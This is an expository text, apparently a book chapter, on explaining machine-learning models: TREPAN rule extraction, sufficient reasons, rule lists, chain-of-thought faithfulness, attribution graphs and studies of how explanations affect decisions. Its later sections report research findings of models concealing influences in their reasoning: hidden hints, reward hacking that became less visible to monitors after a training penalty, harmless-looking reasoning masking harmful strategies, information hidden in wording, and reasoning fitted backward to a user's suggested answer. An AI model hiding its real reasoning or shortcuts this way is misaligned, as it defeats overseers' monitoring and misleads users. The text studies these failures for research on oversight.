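Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, uses only a network's answers, not its weights, to build a decision tree. This is a flow chart of tests in which every path ends in an answer. Methods that only query the network are usually called "pedagogical", and methods that read its weights are called "decompositional" (*A Survey of Neural Trees*, 2022).

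For a network that diagnoses clogged filters, TREPAN would work as follows:

1. It runs the network on all the training cases and replaces the true diagnoses with the network's own. The tree is meant to imitate the network, including its mistakes.
2. It chooses which branch of the tree to extend by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.04. One with only 10% of the cases but 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first.
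3. It collects at least 1,000 cases for the branch. If the training data contain too few, it invents more by drawing a random value for each input, in line with how common that value is in the data, and runs the network on them. The invented cases must pass all the tests higher up the branch.
4. It finds the single test that best separates the network's yes answers from its no answers, such as "the filter is more than three years old".
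5. It tries to improve this test by adding conditions one at a time. The result can be a test such as "at least two of these three are true: the filter is old, the engine spluttered, the battery light is off".
6. It ends a branch once it is confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the cases there. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

Ordinary tree-building programs have few training cases left near the bottom of a tree. TREPAN can always get more by using the network to label new cases. Craven and Shavlik compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the true answers.

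| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Finding promoters (where the reading of a gene begins) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Telling a Congress member's party from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155. The gap narrows if we count individual conditions, because TREPAN's tests contained several. By that count, TREPAN's trees averaged 36 conditions for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5's, and slightly more than C4.5's for heart disease. Craven and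 Shavlik used these counts to measure how comprehensible the trees were and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

### What a fidelity score hides

Rules with 95% fidelity on 1,000 cases give a different output from the model in 50 of them, and readers cannot tell from the percentage which 50. If 950 of the cases are routine and 50 are unusual, the rules can reach 95% by matching the model only on the routine ones.

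The unusual cases may be the ones that need explaining. *NN2Rules* (2022) singles out fidelity on the model's errors as especially interesting, because people often use explanations to understand errors. Craven and Shavlik reported only overall fidelity, but we can work out the rest from their figures for promoters:

1. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the cases. The question had only two possible answers, so exactly one of them was right each time.
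2. The network was 3.0 percentage points more accurate overall. It must therefore have been right in 8.65 points of the disagreements and the tree in 5.65.
3. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all cases. The tree gave the correct answer in 5.65 of those 9.4 points, so it failed to reproduce 60% of the network's errors.

The tree reproduced about 90% of the network's correct answers, but a biologist who used it to learn why the network had misread a piece of DNA would usually be studying a tree that did not make the same mistake. The pattern was weaker in the votes data, where the tree reproduced about 97% of the network's correct answers and about 83% of its errors.

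Rules can agree with a model on every test case and still work differently from it. In the delivery company's records, the filter's age and the distance driven always matched, so a rule about age would agree completely with a model that used only distance. TREPAN partly guards against this by drawing each input separately. It would eventually generate a van with an old filter and low mileage, and the network's output for that van would show which input mattered. But the generated vans also influence the choice of tests, so the tree may use some of its 15 tests on kinds of van that never occur in practice.

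### Rules with a guarantee

Another approach looks for a rule that explains a single decision, rather than the whole model, and has no exceptions. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call this a sufficient reason. It is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are, and no fact can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee.

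Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant either has a high income and no past default, or has a guarantor. One applicant meets all three conditions.

| Facts held fixed | Is approval guaranteed? | Can any fact be dropped? |
|---|---|---|
| High income, no default, guarantor | Yes | Yes |
| High income, no default | Yes | No |
| Guarantor | Yes | No |
| High income | No | – |
| No default | No | – |

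"Because you have a guarantor" and "because you have a high income and no default" are both correct sufficient reasons. They resemble the labels in a truth maintenance system, which list every minimal set of assumptions that supports a belief. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "smallest". It can mean that no fact can be dropped, which is true of both reasons, or that no other reason has fewer facts, which is true only of the guarantor.

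An applicant who hears only about the guarantor may believe that she would lose the loan if the guarantor withdrew. Darwiche and Hirth therefore define the complete reason as all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". It supports statements such as "you would be approved even without a guarantor, because you have a high income and no default".

In the three-input car model, the four-year-old filter and the absence of a battery light together form the only sufficient reason for flagging the filter. The model flags the filter when the score is above zero. With those two facts fixed, the score is at least −2.4 + 3.2 = 0.8, whether or not the engine spluttered. If either fact can vary, the score can fall below zero. The explanation that the model flagged the filter "because the engine spluttered" is therefore plausible but wrong, since the result doesn't depend on the spluttering.

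Anchors, the method that looks for conditions sufficient for a decision, can be seen as an approximation of this idea. It relies on samples, so the conditions it finds may leave out a fact required to guarantee the decision.

### The cost of a guarantee

The standard procedure starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a solver searches for values of the freed inputs that would change the output. If there are none, the input stays free.

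The order in which the procedure frees inputs affects the result. In the loan example, if it frees the guarantor first, it must keep the income and the clean record. If it frees the income first, it can also free the record, leaving only the guarantor. The procedure also can't assume that inputs that are dispensable individually can be freed together. If it freed both the guarantor and the income, the decision would no longer be guaranteed.

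Each step takes a lot of computation for a neural network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that the check is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. The procedure needs to run this check once for every input.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing kinds of model by how much computation such explanations take. Checking whether a set of facts is sufficient is fast for decision trees but not for neural networks. Finding the smallest sufficient set is fast for a model that adds up weighted inputs, NP-complete for a class of diagrams that includes decision trees, and believed to be harder still for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people find understandable,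 and the NP-completeness result suggests it may not, since most people would find a small tree easy to read.

By 2026, the method could handle networks that are small by current standards. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the combined effect of many inputs, similar to Gallant's ranges but more refined, so that it can safely free whole groups at once. On a small network for recognising traffic signs, this took about 7 seconds per image, compared with 185 for the best earlier method. The largest network tested had two residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) and classified pictures of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it, whereas FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per picture. The search freed 476 pixels on average, so the "reason" still contained more than half of the picture.

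The guarantee was also weaker than the one in the loan example. It held only if each colour value of the freed pixels changed by less than 1% of its full range, which a person would hardly notice. It would not apply to a picture in which something hid those pixels.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction and also allowed explanations to express relations between inputs, such as a limit on the sum of two measurements. Their method handled networks of up to 14 layers with 50 neurons each, though some runs timed out. The earlier method they built on never finished on networks with more than four layers. The resulting formulas can take up megabytes, so people need a second program to turn them into pictures. One such program shows how far each pixel of a handwritten digit could darken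 without changing the answer.

### Models that are rules from the start

Developers can avoid extraction by training a model that people can read. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program learns from data and applies in order until one fits. In 2018, Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published a well-known example that predicts whether an American defendant will be arrested again within two years:

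1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret. Like a MYCIN trace, the rule that fires is a faithful explanation because the program used it. As in MYCIN, a rule's meaning also depends partly on its place in the order. The last rule applies only to people who matched none of the first three, so a reader must keep all of them in mind.

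Rudin later argued, in the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that developers should use such models whenever the stakes are high. She reasoned that if an explanation differs from the opaque model in some cases, it is wrong about those cases, and people cannot tell which they are. If it never differs, it computes the same thing as the model, which is then unnecessary. In the heart disease example, a hospital could use the network and accept that the tree misdescribes it for 5.9% of patients, or use the tree and lose 2.7 points of accuracy.

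The second half of the dilemma applies only to explanations of the whole model. "Because you have a guarantor" is completely faithful to the bank's model, which never refuses an applicant who has one, but it can't be used to decide about an applicant who doesn't. Sufficient reasons like this one can therefore be exact without replacing the model, although for large networks they currently take too much computation to find or are too long to be much use.

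Another reply is that extraction can produce the readable model that Rudin wants. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, so a hospital that insisted on a tree would have done better to train a network, extract a tree from it and then discard the network. The hospital would then need to know only the tree's accuracy, not its fidelity to the network, because the tree would be making the decisions.

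### Where readable models keep up

The most common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, present this trade-off as the general tendency, but add that simple models can compete on simpler problems. Rudin replies that when many models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon effect), at least one is likely to be readable, so developers should look for it before settling for an opaque one. This is an expectation about typical data and may not hold for a given problem.

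The idea that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones has held up well for data in tables, such as loan or patient records. In a 2025 study, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common kinds on 20 such datasets and reported no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model works out a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can look at the curve for age and see how the risk rises or falls. Simpler models can be slightly less accurate. This was true in Thackshanaramana's comparison of logistic regression, which allows only straight lines instead of curves.

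Even these models can be hard to read. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a coefficient loses its plain meaning when inputs are correlated. Routine data preparation can also change the units, so a weight per year becomes a weight per standard deviation.

Image and language models are hard to turn into readable rules because of their inputs. A rule list about the brightness of individual pixels would be no easier to understand than a neural network, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. A readable model would need inputs such as "has a beak", and detecting a beak usually takes another neural network. No rule list or additive model comes close to what large language models can do.

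### Can anyone justify an extracted rule?

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model on pneumonia records. One model, which learned rules, produced "if the patient has asthma, the risk is lower". The physicians saw at once that this rule was dangerous and could explain how it had arisen. The neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that no readable rule had revealed.

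The rule was useful because someone who knew medicine could read it and object. The pattern came from the treatment those patients received, which the rule did not include. Extraction can only restate what the model computes, so a faithful rule will repeat any correlation the model has learned.

The person who wrote a MYCIN rule could at least try to give the reason for it. For an extracted rule, someone has to check whether it follows from what is known about the subject. Explanation-based learning did this with formal proofs, and the physicians did it informally. A rule may pass the check, as "an old filter is more likely to be clogged" does, or conflict with accepted knowledge, as the asthma rule did. Many rules will do neither, because no known theory covers them. A test such as "at least two of these three" is particularly hard to justify, because the choice of two rather than three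 comes from a search for the best fit to the network's answers.

Sometimes a rule is justified, but only for a narrower claim than its users have in mind. The rule list for defendants predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. "More than three prior offences" may be a sound reason to expect another arrest but a weaker reason to consider somebody dangerous. A judge can see the condition in the list, but has to know how the police work to decide how much weight to give it.

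## Written reasoning and internal traces in neural networks

Nobody has turned a large language model into rules a person could read, but chains of thought and attribution graphs both look much like a rule trace. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and an attribution graph is a diagram that researchers make of the calculations inside the model.

### How a model writes its reasoning

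A language model produces text one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. It writes a chain of thought in the same way, either because the user told it to think step by step or because its training rewarded this kind of writing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, and then that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

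MYCIN's inference engine recorded each rule it tried in a history tree. A language model has no comparable mechanism for recording its computation. Its written reasoning steps are part of its output, and it produces each one because training made that step likely at that point. The steps can still affect the answer, since they become input for later tokens. But the question also remains in the input, so information can pass from the question to the answer without going through the written steps.

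Barez and colleagues collect several cases in which the steps and the answer came apart:

- Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12.
- A model may write that the triangle's third side is 16 cm and then use 13 cm in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a perimeter of 33 cm.
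- Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, which reduced accuracy by up to 36%. Their written reasoning defended the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. Requiring soundness makes this stricter than the usual definition. If a model miscalculates the third side of a triangle, uses the wrong figure and reports it, the chain describes the process accurately even though the reasoning is bad. A MYCIN trace that displayed a mistaken rule was faithful in the same way, and useful because it exposed the mistake.

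### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers already know:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

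The best-known version is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always favoured a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text to the question changed the model's answer to the hinted one 10,276 times, or in about a third of the runs. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate, which was 56.3% for one model with 32 billion parameters and 81.0% for another.

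DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The choice of judge does matter. When Young scored the same cases by a second method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
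|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in data tags attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method accepted any chain of thought that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", and referred the rest to a panel of three language models. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. This probably explains most of the gap for the professor hint. A model might mention the professor's view, work through the question "independently" and arrive at the professor's answer, but present a different reason for it. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so it is not known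 which method is more accurate.

Other results also suggest that acknowledgement depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high score on one kind of hint may therefore not carry over to another. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also reported systematic underreporting in a test of more than 9,000 cases.

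Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it could also reflect brevity, since a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a sentence or two.

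### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's calculations run in parallel across many components, so any account in ordinary sentences must leave most of them out. On questions that took several steps of reasoning, other measures rated as faithful many of the chains of thought that a hint test had flagged, including more than half for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation.

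Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought does not have to match every internal calculation, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Whether an omission matters depends on which cause is missing. Few readers would mind if the reasoning left out how the model recognised the word "triangle", but a teacher would mind very much if it left out that the answer came from a stolen answer key, even if every written step was correct and had some influence on the result.

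Hint tests also create an artificial situation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful but still had such failures.

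### Tasks that need written steps

A hint test is close to the worst case for a chain of thought, because a model can copy a hinted letter without writing any reasoning. Other tasks are too long to complete without written reasoning. A standard language model performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token, so a long calculation may not fit between the question and the first token of the answer. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

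Suppose a model adds up a repair bill with 60 items and writes a running total. We change the total after item 30 from €600 to €700 and let the model continue. If the final total is €100 too high, the model must be using the written number. Barez and colleagues call such a chain of thought causal. It may still leave out other influences, but the steps it contains helped to produce the answer.

Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that written reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even if it is not a perfect account. A developer who wants to catch a model cheating needs the reasoning to reveal the cheating most of the time, not to describe every calculation.

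However, a model may need its written reasoning even when the meaning of the words doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed after they added meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, because the extra tokens allowed more computation. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young cites, showed that a model can also hide information in the wording of its reasoning. Researchers can check for this by paraphrasing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes, but Barez and colleagues warn that unfamiliar wording may affect the answer for unrelated reasons.

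Developers may also reduce models' need for written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. The more of a task a model can do this way, the weaker the argument that its answer must depend on what it wrote.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

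Training can make a chain of thought less informative even if nobody intends it to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

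| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

We can combine these figures if we assume that the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts had become about four times as common, while mentioned ones had fallen by a tenth. A developer who tracked the model's vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement while its behaviour was getting worse.

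In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the size and speed of the effect could differ in other models. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from Baker and colleagues, whose models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies.

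Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The training itself made the explanation match the behaviour less closely, whereas stored explanations in expert systems stopped matching the code when programmers forgot to update them.

### From input to output in an attribution graph

An attribution graph does not rely on what the model writes. Researchers build it from the numbers inside the network, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by studying a more readable substitute for the model:

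1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons. It uses "features", only a few of which are active at any one time. The version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million of them.
2. They look at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. They run one prompt through the model and add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model for this prompt.
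4. They calculate the direct effect of each active feature on later features and on the output. These effects are the arrows of the graph.
5. They remove the features and arrows that contribute little. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and corrections while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The graph may still have tens of thousands of arrows, so they group related features by hand.
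6. They suppress or replace a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The size of an arrow in step 4 is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. If "Texas" has an activity of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.6, the arrow is 1.2. If a "capital" feature adds 0.6 and a correction subtracts 0.1, the total is 1.7. Without "Texas", the total would be 0.5. If "say Austin" needs a total of at least 1 to become active, then according to the graph, suppressing "Texas" will switch "say Austin" off.

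*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", then tested the trace by changing the model's internal features. The trace was a graph in which "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", it answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

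### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two routes at once:

- One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other route found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". This works like a memorised table for adding single digits.

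The two routes together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers then asked the model how it had arrived at the result. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two routes, with no sign of the method in the reply.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition through different processes. Its descriptions imitate explanations in the training text, most of which presumably come from people who learned to carry the 1 at school. Training shaped the model's two routes for addition because they produced correct sums, whether or not any text described them.

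The model's reply came after the answer, so it is an after-the-fact explanation rather than a chain of thought. Its arithmetic is correct, and anyone can use it to check that the sum is 95. Like the reconstructed explanations of Wick and Thompson's program Rex, it gives a sound argument that the system had not used. But Rex's designers deliberately separated the explanation from the system's reasoning, whereas the user here had asked the model how it got the answer.

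### Checking the written reasoning

Graphs can sometimes show whether a chain of thought is faithful. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

| Task | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | It worked out the square root of 64 | It did calculate the square root of 64 |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | It had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation, and the model had no calculator |
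| Find five times that cosine, after a user suggests that the answer is 4 | The cosine is 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5 | It worked backwards from 4 to 0.8 |

In the last case, the written steps look like ordinary arithmetic and the final answer agrees with them, but the model worked backward from the answer the user suggested and chose 0.8 to fit it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match it. A similar suggestion had no effect on the square root, which the model always calculated correctly.

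The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. They did not test whether the method could detect unfaithful reasoning in a large collection of ordinary conversations, where nobody knows in advance which suggestion or bias to look for.

### How much a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successes, and even those examples cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns. In the cosine example, the graph shows how the suggested answer shaped the reasoning but not why the model attended to the suggestion.

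Without the corrections in step 3, the substitute is a rough copy of the original network. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts on which that model was right but less than 80% confident. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts. The corrections remove this mismatch for a single prompt, but they do not ensure that both networks reach the output in the same way.

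*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical network whose workings are known to show how the substitute can mislead. The substitute replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. In the Dallas example, this would mean arrows from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin", leaving out Texas. The training method can encourage this because it penalises active features, and an intermediate step needs an extra one. Preliminary evidence points to the same problem in real language models, where two types of substitute sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour.

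Step 6 offers some protection, since replacing "Texas" in the original model changed the answer. But researchers can test only the intermediate steps they think of, and they have no reason to look for a step that the graph leaves out.

More people can now make these checks. Neuronpedia, a website for research on how models work internally, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. *circuit-tracer*, a free program available on PyPI, computes the graphs and lets users alter features if someone has already trained a substitute for the model. The program makes the method easier to repeat, but it is still uncertain whether the substitute works like the original.

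### Trace, strategy or justification?

Southwick's three categories for expert systems separate what each method can provide:

| | Chain of thought | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Only for steps that the answer depends on | Partial, and for one output at a time |
| Strategic explanation | Often states a plan, which the model may not have followed | Only if researchers find features that represent a plan |
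| Justification | Often, in terms a reader can check | None |

One of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples shows the difference. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Asked to choose one more symptom to ask about, the model chose visual disturbances. In the graph, her pregnancy and blood pressure most strongly influenced features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these features favoured asking about her sight. When the researchers suppressed them, the model became most likely to ask about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

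This is close to MYCIN's answer to WHY, which also connected a question to the diagnosis it might support. NEOMYCIN could add that it was testing a hypothesis, because it had recorded that task by name. A reader of the graph has to infer the plan from the arrows between diseases and symptoms. Plans are sometimes easier to see, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended in that word, and changing those features changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

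The graph's arrow from high blood pressure to preeclampsia shows that the model connects the two, but it would look the same if the connection were a mistake. The model's written rationale is more useful for judging the connection because a physician can check its claims against a textbook. Its claims were that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances could mean the condition was becoming severe. In this case the rationale also agreed with the graph.

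For 36 + 59, the model's written explanation disagreed with the graph of its internal computation. Which one is more useful depends on who is asking. The written explanation describes carrying the 1, which a child learning addition needs to understand. A programmer trying to find out why the model gets another sum wrong needs the graph, because the model may never have carried anything.

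## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

A physician or loan officer who has to act on a program's advice mainly needs to know whether it is right, whereas a child learning addition or a programmer tracing an error wants to know how the answer was reached. People may want explanations, and accept more advice because of them, without making better decisions, so researchers have to measure these three outcomes separately.

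### What physicians asked for

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from -2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). This is probably the survey that MYCIN's builders later described as covering 200 physicians. The table shows the highest-rated and lowest-rated demands.

| Demand | Average rating |
|---|---|
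| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Physicians gave perfection low ratings, but they could still have cared about accuracy. No human consultant is infallible, and Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert. They also didn't ask anyone in the survey to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better.

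The sample was not typical of the profession. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians who replied, out of 149 contacted. Nearly half of the sample had no experience with computers, so many were rating a kind of program they had never used. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect a very different result nationally, but acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty.

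*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* notes that more and more researchers are calling for explanations in medicine, while some critics would rather see models tested more rigorously.

### Changing people's minds

Ye and Johnson found justifications the most persuasive kind of explanation, but they tested only twenty auditors. A larger experiment by Everett (1994), *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, supports this finding. It had 260 students match products to manufacturing processes with the help of a simulated expert system. Whether the system gave justifications affected most of the opinions students had of it, including how easy they found it to use, which had nothing to do with the justifications. Giving a good reason for one recommendation apparently made students think better of the whole system.

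In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the research on expert systems and similar programs. They found that explanations matter most when the advice surprises people, when people want to learn, or when they lack a fact they need. Well-designed explanations improved people's performance, learning and opinions of the system. But people ignored explanations that took too much effort to get, and Everett found that even a single keystroke could deter them.

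Whether people accept advice can also depend on the wording of its explanation alone. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, showed 116 business students 30 graphs with a computer forecast for each. The students could adjust the forecasts before submitting their own. All of them saw the same forecasts, but the explanations were either long or short and either confident or tentative. Students who read long, confident explanations made smaller changes to the predicted range for the next value.

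Greater acceptance of a program's advice can improve decisions. Gönül and colleagues cite experiments in which students kept overruling a program that was visibly outperforming them, even with real money at stake. The students would have done better if they had been persuaded to accept its advice.

Psychologists have described an "explanation effect", in which people who consider why a claim might be true become more confident that it is. An explanation meant to encourage scrutiny may therefore produce agreement. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites three studies, from 2021 and 2025, in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. Researchers have tried to counter this, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the system's advice. These measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice but did not make people better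 at telling right advice from wrong.

Explanations may encourage scrutiny and agreement at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with advice from an AI system, and gave some of the participants feature attributions with the advice. The direct effect of the attributions was that people less often gave up a correct first judgement for wrong advice. But the attributions also raised people's trust in the system's competence and their sense that it shared more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more of these mistakes. The experiment varied only the explanations, so the link from trust and responsibility to mistakes is a correlation.

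### Better decisions or more agreement

An explanation that only persuades can look useful in an experiment. Suppose people answering yes-or-no questions accept a program's advice 70% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, and an explanation raises both figures by 10 percentage points.

| Share of the advice that is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
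|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 62% | 56% |

The explanations affect people the same way in every row, and they never help anyone tell right advice from wrong. They still raise accuracy by six points when the program is usually right. But people would do even better in that case by following the program every time, which would make 80% of their decisions correct.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that in one group of early studies, explanations helped people do better than they did alone, but not better than the program. Fok and Weld therefore looked for "complementary performance", where a person and a program together do better than either does alone.

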